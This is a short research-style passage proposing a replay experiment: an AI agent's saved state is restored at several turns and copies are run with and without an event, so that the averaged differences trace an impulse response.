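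Shimao and Khern-am-nuai's method could provide such a test. They rebuilt the committee's exact state just before a chosen message, made one change, and let the discussion continue. All 16 continuations without a change reproduced the original exactly, so any difference in the others came from the intervention. For a working agent, the experimenter would save the context, memory files and tool state at turns 5, 20 and 80, then run copies from each point with and without the same event. With random sampling, each comparison would need many runs. The average difference, plotted against the number of turns since the event, would be an impulse response of the agent and its environment together. If the system were time-invariant, the three curves would match.
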